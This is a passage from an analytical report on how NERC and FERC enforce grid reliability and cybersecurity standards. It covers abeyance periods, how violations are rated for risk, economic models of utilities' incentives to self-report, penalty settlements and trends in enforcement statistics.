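The other change in the 2024 filing is an abeyance period for new standards. For a set time after a standard takes effect, the enforcers do not treat a failure to meet it as potential noncompliance if the utility acted in good faith. NERC included this period because it had found that utilities slow down the writing of new rules with what Robb called a "demand for perfection". They want to know exactly how to avoid a violation before they vote.

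NERC defines good faith as "a sincere intention to comply with the standard", based on a reasonable and serious effort to work out how it applies. Utilities still have to implement the standard on time. A utility that has not acted in good faith loses the protection, and the Regional Entity considers this when deciding how closely to monitor it. A standard is a candidate for this protection if it is a high priority, is new or heavily revised, and involves unfamiliar technology, great technical complexity, or a problem for which the industry has no agreed practice.

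NERC pointed to its experience with CIP-014, the standard on physical attacks against substations. Utilities were assessing their risks inconsistently and sometimes inadequately, partly because the requirement was too vague. NERC eventually started a project to rewrite it, but in the meantime enforcers had to process violations that clearer wording might have prevented. During an abeyance period, enforcers could collect the same information about a badly written rule without opening a case against each utility that misread it.

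According to RTO Insider's *NERC Compliance Director Clarifies New Abeyance Rule* (2026), the first standard to receive an abeyance period is EOP-012-3, which concerns cold weather. The period covers only mistakes in calculating a generating unit's "Extreme Cold Weather Temperature" and other failures that follow from a wrong figure. Under the clause, which WECC reproduces in a presentation, these failures go through neither formal enforcement nor the lenient tracks until October 1, 2027. A plant owner who miscalculates the temperature in good faith therefore has less on its record than the utility in the contractor case, which has a compliance exception.

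The owner still has to write to the regulator. WECC asks companies to contact it, fill in a template, and include a "good faith narrative" explaining what they did, which may be nearly as much work as a self-report. These submissions do give NERC information about the standard, if companies believe the promise and come forward.

NERC published guidance on the arrangement in early 2026, and one of its managers stressed to RTO Insider that it was for rare circumstances. The arrangement would not have helped the utility in the contractor case, because the 24-hour rule is years old and well understood.

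NERC has another way to be lenient about a new standard. Under PRC-029-1, solar, wind and battery plants must stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage and frequency. The first deadline was October 1, 2026, but some owners could not finish the necessary work in time because there were too few qualified manufacturers and vendors. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) describes new guidance for enforcement staff on using their discretion in these cases, and a form for tracking them. Unlike abeyance, which suits a rule that companies may misunderstand, this guidance is for cases where owners understand the rule but cannot buy what they need to meet it.

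### The pending change to the rules

The amendment to the Rules of Procedure that NERC was drafting in 2026 deals with who must register. It would create one or more new categories for "computational loads", such as data centers and cryptocurrency mines, which are connecting to the grid quickly and in large numbers. NERC has seen such sites cut their demand or cause large swings within seconds, too fast for grid operators to respond. NERC released draft criteria in April and took comments until mid-May. In July, ReliabilityFirst announced a webinar on possible revisions.

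By September, related work on standards was under way. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026), a presentation to grid operators, lists three planned standards for computational loads and changes to two existing ones. If FERC approves the new categories, the operators of the largest data centers would have to comply with whichever standards apply to them, and they would report violations through the same system that utilities use.

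## How is a violation judged to be minor?

A utility usually avoids a penalty because its Regional Entity has rated the violation as a minimal risk. The utility proposes a rating in its self-report, and the enforcers accept or change it, but neither has a formula to follow. NERC's 2011 petition listed six factors, which FERC set out in its ruling the following March:

- the facts of the case, meaning what happened, why, where and when
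- the standard in question
- two grades from the standards themselves, one for the importance of the requirement and one for how far the utility departed from it
- the potential and actual risk, including anything that reduced the risk while the violation lasted
- the utility's compliance program, including its internal controls and culture
- the utility's compliance history

The grades are only a starting point, so the enforcers also consider details such as the size and location of the equipment, the effect on neighboring utilities, and whether the rule concerns real-time operations or long-term planning.

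The last two factors describe the utility more than the violation. Good internal controls can make a lapse less dangerous, because someone will notice it sooner, but a utility's past record doesn't change what an intruder could have done with an unpatched server. The list therefore mixes how dangerous the violation was with how much leniency the utility deserves. FERC complained that NERC had not made clear how it would apply the six factors or keep the regions consistent.

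NERC's *Registered Entity Self-Report and Mitigation Plan User Guide* (2024) defines the three levels of risk. A violation is minimal if nothing serious could have happened and the protections in place were complete or significant. It is moderate if something serious could have happened and there were only some protections. The serious level covers extended outages, cascading blackouts and systemic failures, as well as deliberate violations and gross negligence.

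A violation that could have had serious consequences, but where the protections were strong, fits neither the minimal definition nor the moderate one. CIP violations can easily fall into this gap, because many computers in a control center's network could in principle give an intruder a route to the equipment that runs the grid. The guide also allows a minimal rating if the impact was "insignificant, minor, or limited". That would fill the gap, but if "impact" means what actually happened, this provision conflicts with guidance FERC gave in 2012.

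### "No harm, no foul"

The potential risk of a violation is the damage it could have caused. The actual risk is the danger that remained given the protections in place at the time. Actual harm is the damage that followed, and most violations cause none. NERC's petition used the term "actual risk", and FERC warned that enforcers might take it to mean actual harm and call a violation's risk low because nothing had gone wrong.

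FERC found the great majority of the risk ratings in the early FFT cases satisfactory but used several of the others as lessons. In one Texas case, a technician had to drill into a substation floor next to the protective relays for a 345-kilovolt line. Relays detect a fault and disconnect the line before damage spreads. The technician switched off both the primary and the backup relays so that the vibration would not trip them, and did not tell the transmission operator until four minutes later. The filing rated the potential risk as moderate and the actual risk as minimal, because the violation was brief and affected only part of the line's protection.

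FERC thought those four minutes could have put the grid at serious risk. If the violation was rated minimal risk because no fault occurred, the rating relied on a "no harm, no foul" theory, which FERC rejected. The short duration made a fault less likely, but it did not show what harm a fault would have caused.

NERC's guide now illustrates the same point with a tree that grew too close to a 230-kilovolt line and caused a fault. The line disconnected and came back five seconds later, and no customer lost power. In the guide's example of a poor self-report, the utility rates the risk as low because of this outcome. In the acceptable version, it rates the risk as moderate because poor tree-trimming could have caused a lasting outage. It explains that the risk was no higher because the line was carrying only 20 percent of its capacity and the utility had plans for coping without it.

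A utility can still argue that its precautions reduced the risk. FERC accepted a minimal-risk rating for a power company that had repeatedly run three generators in manual voltage control over three years without telling the transmission operator. The company had used manual mode while starting the units, as their design required, and the startup procedures helped keep the system stable. These precautions counted because they were in place during the violation.

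FERC also wanted ratings based on facts instead of assumptions. A utility in Florida had failed to document and publish its requirements for connecting new facilities to its network. The filing called the risk minimal, partly on the assumption that engineers would have discussed all the requirements with each applicant. FERC did not see how that assumption supported the rating.

FERC also would not accept a minimal rating if a violation revealed a serious weakness in the utility's procedures. Another company's procedures did not clearly define a "misoperation" of its protection equipment, so employees disagreed about what to record and missed some possible cases. FERC agreed with the enforcers that this was a moderate risk, because the same equipment could keep failing without anyone investigating.

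The CIP case among FERC's examples concerned two contractors who were missing from a utility's list of people with access to critical computers. The filing rated the risk as minimal because the utility later decided that the computers were not critical. FERC objected to this reason but not to the rating. The utility had classified the computers as critical at the time, so the enforcers should have judged the risk as it stood during the violation. Otherwise, a utility could make an old violation look safer by reclassifying its equipment.

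By this reasoning, the clean door and login records in the earlier example of the dismissed technician are weak support for a minimal rating, because they prove only that no harm occurred. The technician's return of the device needed for remote login is a better argument, because it prevented remote access while the login was still active. It would not have stopped the technician from using the badge, so the utility should also explain what the badge opened and who would have noticed its use.

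### Repeat violations

FFT cases count in a utility's compliance history, but FERC did not want enforcers simply to add up the entries. A poor record might reflect bad training rather than indifference, and a record full of self-reports might be a good sign. NERC told FERC in 2012 that it also considers earlier violations by a utility's affiliates. Under the current guide, a utility should disclose whether it or an affiliate has reported a similar violation, and explain why the earlier fix did not prevent the new one.

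Compliance exceptions generally do not count toward later penalties, unless a poor correction contributes to a serious violation. In 2015, FERC gave the example of a company that receives a compliance exception for rating a power line's capacity incorrectly. The company corrects that line's rating but not that of another line with the same problem. The second line later sags into a tree, a serious violation that a more thorough correction could have prevented.

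After a less serious repeat violation, the Regional Entity reconsiders whether the utility still qualifies for compliance exceptions on that subject. FERC did not prescribe the answer, because a repeat violation can be a sign of either good or weak controls.

If a utility reports ten late patch evaluations, their causes are more informative than their number. If an analyst's absence caused the first late evaluation and another absence caused the fifth, the repair made after the first one did not work. If the ten had unrelated causes and the utility found each within days, its controls for detecting lapses are probably working. FERC reserved the right to review a case when it sees a pattern of violations and NERC has not explained why leniency is still appropriate.

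A clean history does not guarantee leniency either. NERC's *A-1 Public Non-CIP* (2019), a spreadsheet of penalty cases, includes a utility with no relevant earlier violations. ReliabilityFirst still chose a settlement over an FFT because of how long both of the utility's violations had lasted and how they were discovered. It wanted to send "a message" that would encourage compliance. In cases like this, both deterrence and risk affect the outcome.

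### When minor lapses combine

FERC also saw a problem with rating violations one at a time, because several violations may each pose little risk alone but a higher risk together, whether they appear in the same filing or in different ones. FERC worried that splitting up violations discovered at the same time could produce "an inaccurate overall risk assessment", and it told NERC to explain how it would handle them.

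Looking beyond the affected computer matters especially in cybersecurity, which relies on layers of protection. ReliabilityFirst's *Risk Assessment Guidelines* (2024) give the example of a utility that forgets to track patches for a computer inside its protected network. The utility calls the potential harm minimal because the computer controls no grid equipment. It should have considered the whole network, because an intruder who took over that computer could use it to attack more important ones.

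The same mistake can happen with several violations. Suppose a utility checks its security in late June, finds three lapses, and fixes them by June 24.

| Lapse | Duration | Why it looks minor alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-004: a dismissed contractor's remote login remained active | June 1 to 10 | The login reached only a gateway computer. The server behind it had no open port that the gateway could use, and its software was up to date. |
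| CIP-010: a technician opened a network port on the server without authorization and did not record it | April 14 to June 24 | Only someone with a valid login could reach the port, and the server's software was up to date. |
| CIP-007: the utility was late in evaluating a patch for a dangerous flaw in the server's software | May 20 to June 24 | An intruder would need both a valid login and an open port, and the records showed no such port. |

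From June 1 to June 10, none of these explanations was true, because each relied on protections that the other lapses had removed. Anyone with the contractor's password could have logged in to the gateway, connected to the server through the unrecorded port, and used the flaw to take over the server. From there, the intruder could have tried to reach the control computers.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this can change the risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone attempts this attack during those ten days, and that each of the three protections, when working, has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to stop it. If all three work, the chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000. If one is missing, the chance is 1 in 1,000, and each report would imply this figure if its author assumed that the other two protections worked. If all three are missing, the chance is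 1 in 10.

A sample chart in ReliabilityFirst's guidelines rates risk by the likelihood of an event and the megawatts of generating capacity or customer demand that could be lost. For a loss of 300 to 1,000 megawatts, the rating is minimal at a likelihood of 1 in 1,000, moderate at 1 in 20, and high at 1 in 5. The utility could therefore submit three reports with minimal ratings about a situation that was at least a moderate risk.

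Under NERC's current guide, a utility files a separate self-report for each requirement, containing only the information relevant to that requirement. This makes the cases easier to sort but also makes this kind of mistake easier to make. The guide does include an instruction to check whether the same facts violated other standards, and ReliabilityFirst advises utilities to consider "multiple holes in layered security" when estimating likelihood. Both precautions depend on someone comparing the reports. A self-logging utility has a slight advantage because it would probably enter all three lapses in the same quarterly log.

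A reviewer also needs to know when each protection was missing and which computers it protected. If the utility had closed the port in May, the three lapses would never have left this route open, though the utility might still have reported them together. FERC returned to the problem in 2015 and told NERC to explain in its annual reports how the new system would help it spot the kind of minor mistakes that cause major events.

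### Rating the risk from an unknown attacker

Engineers can estimate how often relays fail from records of many similar relays. Attackers are harder to predict because they look for weak points and change their methods when defenses improve. A utility rarely knows who might have attacked during a violation or how skilled they would have been.

ReliabilityFirst recommends that trained experts estimate the likelihood using threat reports, technical publications and past incidents. It also suggests that they practice making estimates and recognizing cognitive biases. The advice is sensible, but successful attacks on the grid are too rare for experts to learn much from their mistakes. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 will probably never find out whether 1 in 100 would have been closer.

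Small disagreements about likelihood can change the rating. For a possible loss of 1,000 to 2,500 megawatts, ReliabilityFirst's chart gives a minimal rating at a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 and a moderate one at 1 in 1,000. Two competent analysts could easily differ by a factor of ten in estimating the likelihood of an attack by someone unknown, and their utilities could end up on different enforcement tracks. If the possible loss is above 2,500 megawatts, the rating is at least moderate, however unlikely the attack.

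Other parts of the rating are easier to check. For a missed patch, ReliabilityFirst asks how many devices were affected and of what type, how severe the flaw was, and what the unpatched program does. Staff can also check whether a server was connected to the control computers. A minimal rating is fairly reliable if the network's design kept an intruder away from anything important, but much less so if it assumes that no capable attacker would have noticed the weakness.

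When NERC asked in 2013 to include some moderate-risk violations in the FFT program, it argued that experience gave it "confidence" in the regions' ability to rate them accurately, and added that NERC and FERC would check the results. The checks have been favorable. FERC staff agreed with every risk rating they sampled in 2016, according to Balch & Bingham's *FERC Issues Notice of Review for FFT and CE Programs* (2016). But the reviewers apply the same criteria to the same facts and have no better information about the attackers, so they can only confirm that the enforcers followed the method.

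According to FERC, NERC also admitted in 2013 that the regions had assessed potential risk inconsistently, with differences both between regions and within some of them. The regions had developed their own tools without enough coordination, and some had not properly documented their reasons for rating a risk as minimal. NERC said that the quality of the ratings had improved, but FERC noted that NERC offered little support for this beyond mentioning its training sessions.

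FERC nevertheless concluded that the program had produced reasonable outcomes. Outcomes can be reasonable even when the reasoning is inconsistent, because many violations are minor by any reasonable standard. The inconsistency matters more in borderline cases, and FERC noted that NERC had not given detailed criteria for moderate risk. NERC defined minimal and moderate risk the following year. The 2024 guide still uses those definitions, which do not cover violations that could have had serious consequences without strong protections.

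## When does it pay a utility to report itself?

Suppose an analyst discovers in October that a patch evaluation due in April was late. The Regional Entity may never find out. The utility can report the violation, or it can fix whatever still needs fixing and keep quiet. Economists have a standard model of this choice. Arun Malik analyzed it for pollution in 1993, and Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) independently developed a version for law enforcement in general.

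### The price of reporting

A simple form of the model needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the enforcers find the violation without the utility's help
- *F*, the penalty if they do
- *r*, the penalty if the utility reports it first
- *w*, the utility's cost of handling the case, mostly staff time spent on collecting evidence and answering questions

A utility that reports pays *r* + *w* for certain. A utility that keeps quiet pays *F* + *w*, but only if the enforcers find the violation, so its expected cost is *p*(*F* + *w*). Reporting pays when

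*r* + *w* < *p*(*F* + *w*)

Suppose the chance of detection is 1 in 5, the penalty is $100,000 and the handling cost is $10,000. Keeping quiet then costs $22,000 on average, a fifth of the combined $110,000.

| Penalty after a report | Total cost of reporting | Expected cost of keeping quiet | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $60,000 | $22,000 | No |
| $12,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 | It makes no difference |
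| $0 | $10,000 | $22,000 | Yes |

In this example, halving the penalty for utilities that come forward isn't nearly enough to make reporting worthwhile. Kaplow and Shavell suspected that many real schemes also offer too little, because the discount is often modest even when an offender who keeps quiet has a good chance of escaping punishment.

A reporting penalty of zero solves that problem but weakens deterrence, because utilities spend money on prevention partly to avoid the cost of violations. If a utility could only keep quiet, each violation would cost it $22,000 on average. With a reporting penalty just under $12,000, a reported violation costs about the same, so the utility has the same reason to prevent it, and the enforcers also hear about it. With a reporting penalty of zero, the cost falls to $10,000, so prevention is worth less. In Kaplow and Shavell's version, which leaves out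 the offender's handling costs, the best reporting penalty is *pF*, or $20,000 here. The economists Guerrero and Innes found signs of this trade-off in data from US states, where limited immunity for companies that reported their own environmental violations tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

Kaplow and Shavell also expected self-reporting to save the authority money, since it need not examine anyone who has confessed. That saving is doubtful for the grid, because auditors check many requirements in one visit, and a report about one late patch evaluation doesn't cancel the visit. Kaplow and Shavell saw the same limit in traffic policing. Even if drivers announced their illegal left turns in advance, the police would need almost as many officers at the roadside to catch everyone else. Processing the reports would also cost a lot compared with the harm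 from most driving offenses, and a patch evaluation that is two days late is a similarly minor violation.

A better reason to want reports of minor violations is that they may lead to repairs. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes 1999) added this benefit to the theory. In its model, companies that don't report clean up only when the authority catches them, so a report leads to a repair that might otherwise never happen.

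This fits some CIP violations better than others. A utility that finds that a dismissed contractor's login still works will presumably disable it whether or not it reports the violation, because that takes a minute and leaving the login active is dangerous. The more expensive part of the repair is finding out why the login stayed active and changing the process, and a utility that doesn't report can skip this.

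Enforcers can help a utility find the cause of a violation, as a case described by ReliabilityFirst shows. A utility had failed to evaluate and install a security patch for its firewalls, and in its self-report it attributed the failure to human error. Enforcement staff found that the employee responsible had transferred from another unit and had not been adequately trained in the patch process for those devices, a problem that a reminder to be more careful would not have fixed. But getting a full account of the violation took several rounds of questions over 18 months, so *w* was large for both sides.

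### Whether to look in the first place

A utility can report only the violations it knows about, and it may prefer not to know. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) illustrate the problem with the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, in *Environmental Self-Auditing*. Coors paid for a costly environmental review, discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions, and disclosed the results. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state would never have known about the emissions without the company's investigation.

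Looking for violations also makes enforcers more likely to find them, because an internal review creates records and more employees who might talk about what it found. Suppose the chance of detection in the earlier example is 1 in 10 if the utility has never looked and 1 in 5 once it has. A violation the utility doesn't know about then costs it $11,000 on average. Once it finds the violation, keeping quiet costs $22,000 on average, and reporting costs about the same if the reporting penalty is just under $12,000. The utility would therefore have been better off not looking, even though it will report what it finds.

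Looking for violations is worthwhile only if finding and reporting one costs the utility less than the $11,000 it would expect to pay if it remained unaware of the violation. Even if the search is free, the penalty for a reported violation must be below $1,000. If the search costs $5,000 for each violation it uncovers, looking isn't worthwhile even with no penalty, because the utility would spend $15,000 to avoid an expected $11,000.

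Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a larger fine for a company that has not looked for violations. In this example, a penalty of $210,000 for a utility that never searched would bring its expected cost to $22,000 as well. Not searching would no longer be cheaper, and the utility would gain from searching whenever an early repair saved it more than it spent on the search.

The regulator usually can't tell which companies have investigated themselves, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose basing fines on clues, such as how the violation came to light. In their example, the regulator catches 30 percent of violators that investigated themselves and 15 percent of those that didn't. Incriminating internal documents turn up in 70 percent of the first group's cases and 20 percent of the second group's. If the fine is one and one-third times the harm when such documents turn up and eight times the harm when they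 don't, both groups expect to pay exactly the cost of the harm, so a company would lose nothing by keeping honest records of its problems. (The article prints "one-third" for the lower fine, but that figure doesn't satisfy its equations.)

An internal memo about a violation that a utility never reported may show enforcers of the CIP standards that the utility was looking for violations. But it may also be evidence of concealment, which the enforcers consider when they set a penalty.

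The CIP standards partly avoid the problem by making some checks compulsory. For example, NERC's *Notice of Penalty* (2019) for an unnamed utility in the Florida region includes a failure to verify every quarter that each person with access had an authorization on record. Not checking was itself a violation, whatever the check would have found. This resembles the higher fine for companies that don't look, but it only works for problems that a standard requires utilities to check for.

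### When there is no penalty either way

Enforcers already impose no penalty for minor violations that utilities report, but they have often imposed none for minor violations that utilities did not report. About half of the early FFT cases came from audits or other outside checks. A violation found in an audit can also qualify for a compliance exception, because eligibility depends on the risk and any aggravating factors.

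If *r* and *F* are both zero, the condition for reporting becomes *w* < *pw*, which is never true, because even certain detection would only make the two costs equal. With the earlier numbers, reporting costs the utility $10,000 in staff time, and keeping quiet costs $2,000 on average. A utility that considered only penalties and paperwork would have no reason to report a minor violation, so FERC's worry in 2012 that leniency would make utilities less vigilant was reasonable.

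Utilities do report minor violations in large numbers, so the simple calculation must leave something out. One thing it omits is the chance that a violation found by an auditor would bring a penalty. A lapse that looks minor now may have lasted three years by the time an auditor sees it, and the Regional Entity may then rate it as a moderate risk. The auditor may also find it alongside others with the same cause. In the 2019 case outside the CIP standards, ReliabilityFirst chose a settlement over an FFT to send a message, and one of its two reasons was how the violation was discovered.

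When reporting brings no penalty, it pays if *F* is greater than *w*(1 − *p*)/*p*. This threshold is $40,000 if the handling cost is $10,000 and the chance of detection is 1 in 5. The penalty doesn't have to be certain, since a 1 in 5 chance that the auditor's discovery leads to a $200,000 penalty has the same expected value. Managers who dislike risk would report even if the expected penalty were somewhat lower.

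Under the formula, reducing paperwork also lowers the threat needed to make reporting pay. The enforcers can't lower a reporting penalty that is already zero, but they can lower *w*, the cost of handling a case. If *w* fell from $10,000 to $2,000, the necessary threat would fall from $40,000 to $8,000. NERC's plan for shorter files could therefore encourage reporting, although NERC presented it mainly as a way to process cases faster.

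Utilities can reduce *w* by writing better reports. ReliabilityFirst has received 300 to 500 cases a year for the past decade and generally gives priority to the riskier and older ones. It complains that some utilities paste the same list of security controls into every report, including controls that have little to do with the violation. Pasting the list saves an hour of writing but leads to more questions later, some of them because the list contradicts other facts in the report.

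The chance of detection also varies with the type of violation. A late patch evaluation leaves a dated record, and an auditor who samples the right month will see it. If a technician opens a network port without authorization and closes it a week later, an auditor may find little evidence. The model therefore predicts that utilities will be more likely to report violations that leave records, regardless of how dangerous they are.

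### Other reasons to come forward

When a case does lead to a penalty, the enforcers can reward a self-report more directly by reducing the amount. NERC's Sanction Guidelines, an appendix to its Rules of Procedure, list the factors that can raise or lower a penalty. The Regional Entity may give credit for a self-report if the utility submitted it reasonably promptly, typically within three months of discovering the violation. ReliabilityFirst tells utilities that the credit may be "substantial". Cooperation is a separate factor that can either reduce or increase the initial penalty, according to *Considerations in Applying Credit in Penalty Assessments for an Entity's Cooperation* (Hattery, 2022).

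This credit helps with moderate and serious violations but not with one that ends as a compliance exception, because there is no penalty to reduce. The credit is also discretionary, so a utility can't work out *r* before deciding whether to report. Reporting a moderate violation can also increase a later penalty, because the case stays in the utility's compliance history.

**Trust and audit scope.** The Regional Entities fit their audits to each utility's risks and internal controls, so a utility that shows it can find its own mistakes may get a narrower audit, while one that reports nothing can get a broader one. ReliabilityFirst expects even healthy compliance programs to have some violations in frequent tasks such as patching and removing access, and it warns that a record of zero violations can be more worrying than several self-reports. Not reporting may therefore raise *p*. For a utility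 that can self-log, reports also help maintain the Regional Entity's confidence in its controls.

Kaplow and Shavell similarly concluded, in a more general version of their model where people can commit acts of different severity, that the authority should most often examine people who claim to have done nothing wrong. It should still examine some of those who admit to minor acts, because they may be hiding worse ones.

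Pfaff and Sanchirico also worried that a company might disclose its lesser violations to make the regulator less suspicious, and so protect the serious ones from discovery. A utility could report every late patch evaluation, earn a reputation for openness, and say nothing about a badly designed firewall. ReliabilityFirst partly addresses this by treating self-reports as a good sign only if they come from effective controls and the violations are narrow and short-lived. But a utility with something to hide would choose to report exactly those violations. Enforcers can counter this only by continuing to look for problems the utility has not reported.

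If the Regional Entity asks for a self-certification on patch management, a manager who knows about the late evaluation in April must either disclose it or make a false statement. NERC's guide classes deliberate violations as serious, so lying about a trivial lapse could be far more expensive than admitting it. This risk deters only people who know about the lapse, so it gives a utility another reason not to look for lapses.

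Several people usually know about a violation once a utility has found it. In ReliabilityFirst's firewall case, an outside vendor discovered the missing patch during a security assessment, and the utility's compliance staff confirmed it. Any of these people could later tell an auditor or file a complaint. Pfaff and Sanchirico give the example of a disgruntled employee who learned damaging details by taking part in an internal review. A manager who wants to keep a violation quiet has to trust everyone who worked on it, including those who later leave the company.

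### How credit worked in penalty settlements

The Florida notice shows how enforcers weigh these factors. It covers ten violations of the CIP standards, which the utility settled for $301,000. The Florida Reliability Coordinating Council (FRCC), then a Regional Entity, rated one violation as serious, seven as moderate and two as minimal. The serious one involved failures to track patches, evaluate them, and install them or plan an alternative. FRCC counted earlier patching violations against the utility. It gave a small credit for a compliance program that had worked until a major revision of the CIP standards, and another for cooperation, especially by senior managers. It also noted that there was no evidence of an attempt to conceal a violation.

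FRCC put no dollar value on any of the credits in its list of factors, so another utility reading the notice would learn that cooperation helps but not how much.

One of the two minimal-risk violations was a failure to remove a former employee's access to stored information by the end of the next day. A utility would normally expect a compliance exception for this, but here it was part of a six-figure settlement. Minor violations are therefore less certain to escape a penalty when they are found alongside more serious ones caused by the same management failure.

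Self-reporting a long violation doesn't guarantee leniency. NERC's *A-2 Public CIP* (2019), a spreadsheet of penalty cases, lists a utility's $115,000 settlement with ReliabilityFirst. The utility had itself reported one of the violations, a failure to apply protections required by CIP-005, the standard on electronic access. The failure lasted from September 2014 to November 2017.

Enforcers also reward utilities for being open after a case has begun. E&E News' *Twin $1M fines add to record year for grid enforcement* describes two settlements of $1 million each in which auditors credited the utilities for being open throughout years of site visits, interviews and document requests. This credit makes investigations easier, but it gives a utility no reason to report itself before one starts.

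In January 2019, NERC filed a much larger settlement, of $10 million for 127 violations. The previous record was $2.7 million. According to *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, NERC concluded that the violations together posed a serious risk to the grid. Many had lasted a long time or happened repeatedly.

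Management's conduct increased the penalty. NERC found that managers had "passively accepted" earlier violations and allowed a culture in which systemic problems continued for more than five years. It also blamed poor communication between business units. Earl Shockley, a former regulator quoted in E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*, called it "a culture problem". By this reasoning, a utility that reports its violations but tolerates their causes can still expect a large penalty.

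On top of the $10 million fine, the company agreed to create a central department to oversee its compliance with the CIP standards, buy company-wide tools for tracking equipment and access, and hold annual compliance drills. NERC redacted the company's name, but Steptoe notes that E&E News and the *Wall Street Journal* confirmed its identity soon afterward. For a large utility, *F* can therefore include new spending and bad publicity as well as the fine.

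These settlements give a rough idea of how likely detection has to be before reporting pays. The table assumes that handling a case costs $10,000 and that a reported violation brings no penalty.

| Source of the average penalty | Average per violation | Reporting pays if the chance of detection is above |
|---|---|---|
| All Notices of Penalty filed by March 2012 | Under $6,000 | About 63 percent |
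| The Florida settlement | $30,100 | About 25 percent |
| The $10 million settlement | About $79,000 | About 11 percent |

The average penalties in both settlements include those for dangerous violations, so a utility with a single late patch evaluation should expect a much smaller penalty if an auditor finds it. On these terms alone, reporting would pay only if detection were very likely. A utility with dozens of related lapses has more reason to report, because together they could lead to a large settlement.

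### Reports made just before an audit

A utility may get no credit for reporting itself once it has been notified of an audit. The Florida utility discovered all ten violations while preparing for an audit and self-reported them. FRCC gave it credit for the three reports that arrived before FRCC sent the audit notification letter, but not for the seven that arrived afterward.

There is a good argument for reducing the credit once an audit letter arrives. Kaplow and Shavell reason that the discount for confessing should depend on how likely the authority was to catch the offender anyway, so it should be large if the police have little evidence and small if they have a lot. An audit letter similarly raises the chance of detection for violations that the auditors are likely to examine. Suppose the chance rises from 1 in 5 to 9 in 10. With a $100,000 penalty and a $10,000 handling cost, keeping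 quiet now costs $99,000 on average. Reporting also incurs the handling cost, so it pays if the reduced penalty is below $89,000. Enforcers therefore need to offer a discount of just over 11 percent, compared with more than 88 percent before the letter.

Even a small discount can matter, because without any credit, reporting costs the utility $110,000, while waiting for the auditors costs $99,000. The Florida utility submitted the seven late reports anyway. It may have wanted to avoid appearing to conceal the violations, and the small credit FRCC gave for cooperation may have made up for some of the self-reporting credit FRCC refused.

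The approaching audit probably also explains why the utility was looking. Normally, a search can double the chance of detection, as in the earlier example. Shortly before an audit, the auditors may find the violation even if the utility hasn't looked, so not looking protects it much less. Suppose the chance of detection is 8 in 10 without a search and 9 in 10 with one. A violation the utility doesn't know about then costs it $88,000 on average. Finding the violation and reporting it for a penalty of $50,000 brings the total to $60,000, so the search is worthwhile if it costs less than $28,000.

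Reports made before an audit have some value even if fear prompted them. FRCC verified that the Florida utility had fixed all ten violations, including the serious patching failures, by the end of September 2018. The auditors might have missed some of them, since audits often rely on samples.

FRCC's approach is weak because the date of the letter doesn't show why a utility searched. A utility that knows roughly when its next audit is due can review its records a month before the letter arrives and qualify for the same credit as one that checks all year. But a utility with good controls finds a missed patch or a login that should have been disabled within weeks, while one that searches only before audits may find lapses that are years old. The start and discovery dates of each violation would help a Regional Entity tell the two apart, and would be a better basis for credit than the date of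 the letter.

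## Do the enforcement figures show more candor and faster repair?

NERC and the Regional Entities cut their backlog of open violations by nearly 50 percent in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). Most of the reduction seems to have come in the second half of the year, because by the end of June they had cleared only about 18 percent of the cases from 2024 and earlier. NERC counted 863 new cases in the first half of the year, about as many as in the same period of 2024, so a drop in new cases doesn't explain the progress in those months.

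A smaller backlog reflects the enforcers' speed. It doesn't show that utilities are fixing problems faster, because enforcers can close a case before the repair is finished or leave it open for a year afterward. Other figures better reflect utilities' own behavior, though they cover all the reliability standards, not only the CIP standards.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
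| Share of violations that utilities found themselves | About 70% (2011) | 87% (2024), nearly 80% (first half of 2025) |
| New cases per month | About 200 (2011) | About 144 (first half of 2025) |
| Share of cases rated minimal risk | About 70% (2013 and 2014) | Over 90% (first half of 2025) |
| Share of cases closed as compliance exceptions | 74% (2020 to early November 2024) | About 83% (2024) |

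Violations of the CIP standards make up a large part of these totals. RTO Insider reported more than 800 violations of five CIP standards in 2025, compared with 89 for the most-reported standard outside cybersecurity. If the second half of the year was like the first, those five accounted for nearly half of all new cases.

### Who finds the violations

The rising share of violations that utilities identify themselves looks like the best evidence of candor. NERC treats large numbers of self-reports and self-logs as a sign that utilities are good at detecting their own lapses.

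But the share of violations that utilities identify themselves can also rise because others find fewer. In 2011, there were about 200 new cases a month. Utilities identified 70 percent of them, or roughly 140, and auditors and others found the remaining 60. In the first half of 2025, the monthly numbers were about 115 and 29. The utilities' share rose because discoveries by others fell by about half, while their own fell only somewhat.

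The self-identified share may have risen because utilities now fix most problems before an auditor arrives. The rise may also reflect the 2015 switch to audits based on each utility's risks, since an auditor who checks fewer requirements will usually find fewer violations. The share would then rise even if no utility had become more forthcoming. The comparison is also rough because the standards have changed since 2011.

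The share can also change quickly. It fell from 87 percent in 2024 to nearly 80 percent in the first half of 2025, but this may not reflect a decline in candor. About 70 additional discoveries by auditors would be enough to cause the drop, with no change in what utilities reported. One badly run company can have that many violations, and the record settlement of 2019 covered 127.

### Did leniency change how much utilities reported?

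The first year of the FFT program was the closest thing to a test of whether leniency makes utilities less vigilant, as FERC feared, or more vigilant, as Lotterhos expected. Self-reports fell slightly in three of the eight regions that then existed, rose in three, and did not increase in the other two.

These results support neither side. If the program had strongly encouraged or discouraged reporting, most regions should have moved in the same direction. A small effect could easily be hidden by other changes that year, and every region started FFT at the same time, which left no region without it for comparison.

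Later figures have the same problem in a different form. WECC reported in May 2026 that self-reports under the CIP standards had increased by 50 percent in four years in the West, with notable rises in violations of the rules on patching and on the physical security of computer systems. Suppose a utility in the region had 400 patch deadlines in 2022, missed four, and reported two. In 2026 it reports three, an increase of 50 percent. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

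- It still misses four deadlines, but now finds and reports three of them.
- It now misses six and still reports half.
- It has bought more equipment and has 600 deadlines. It misses and reports them at the same rates as before.

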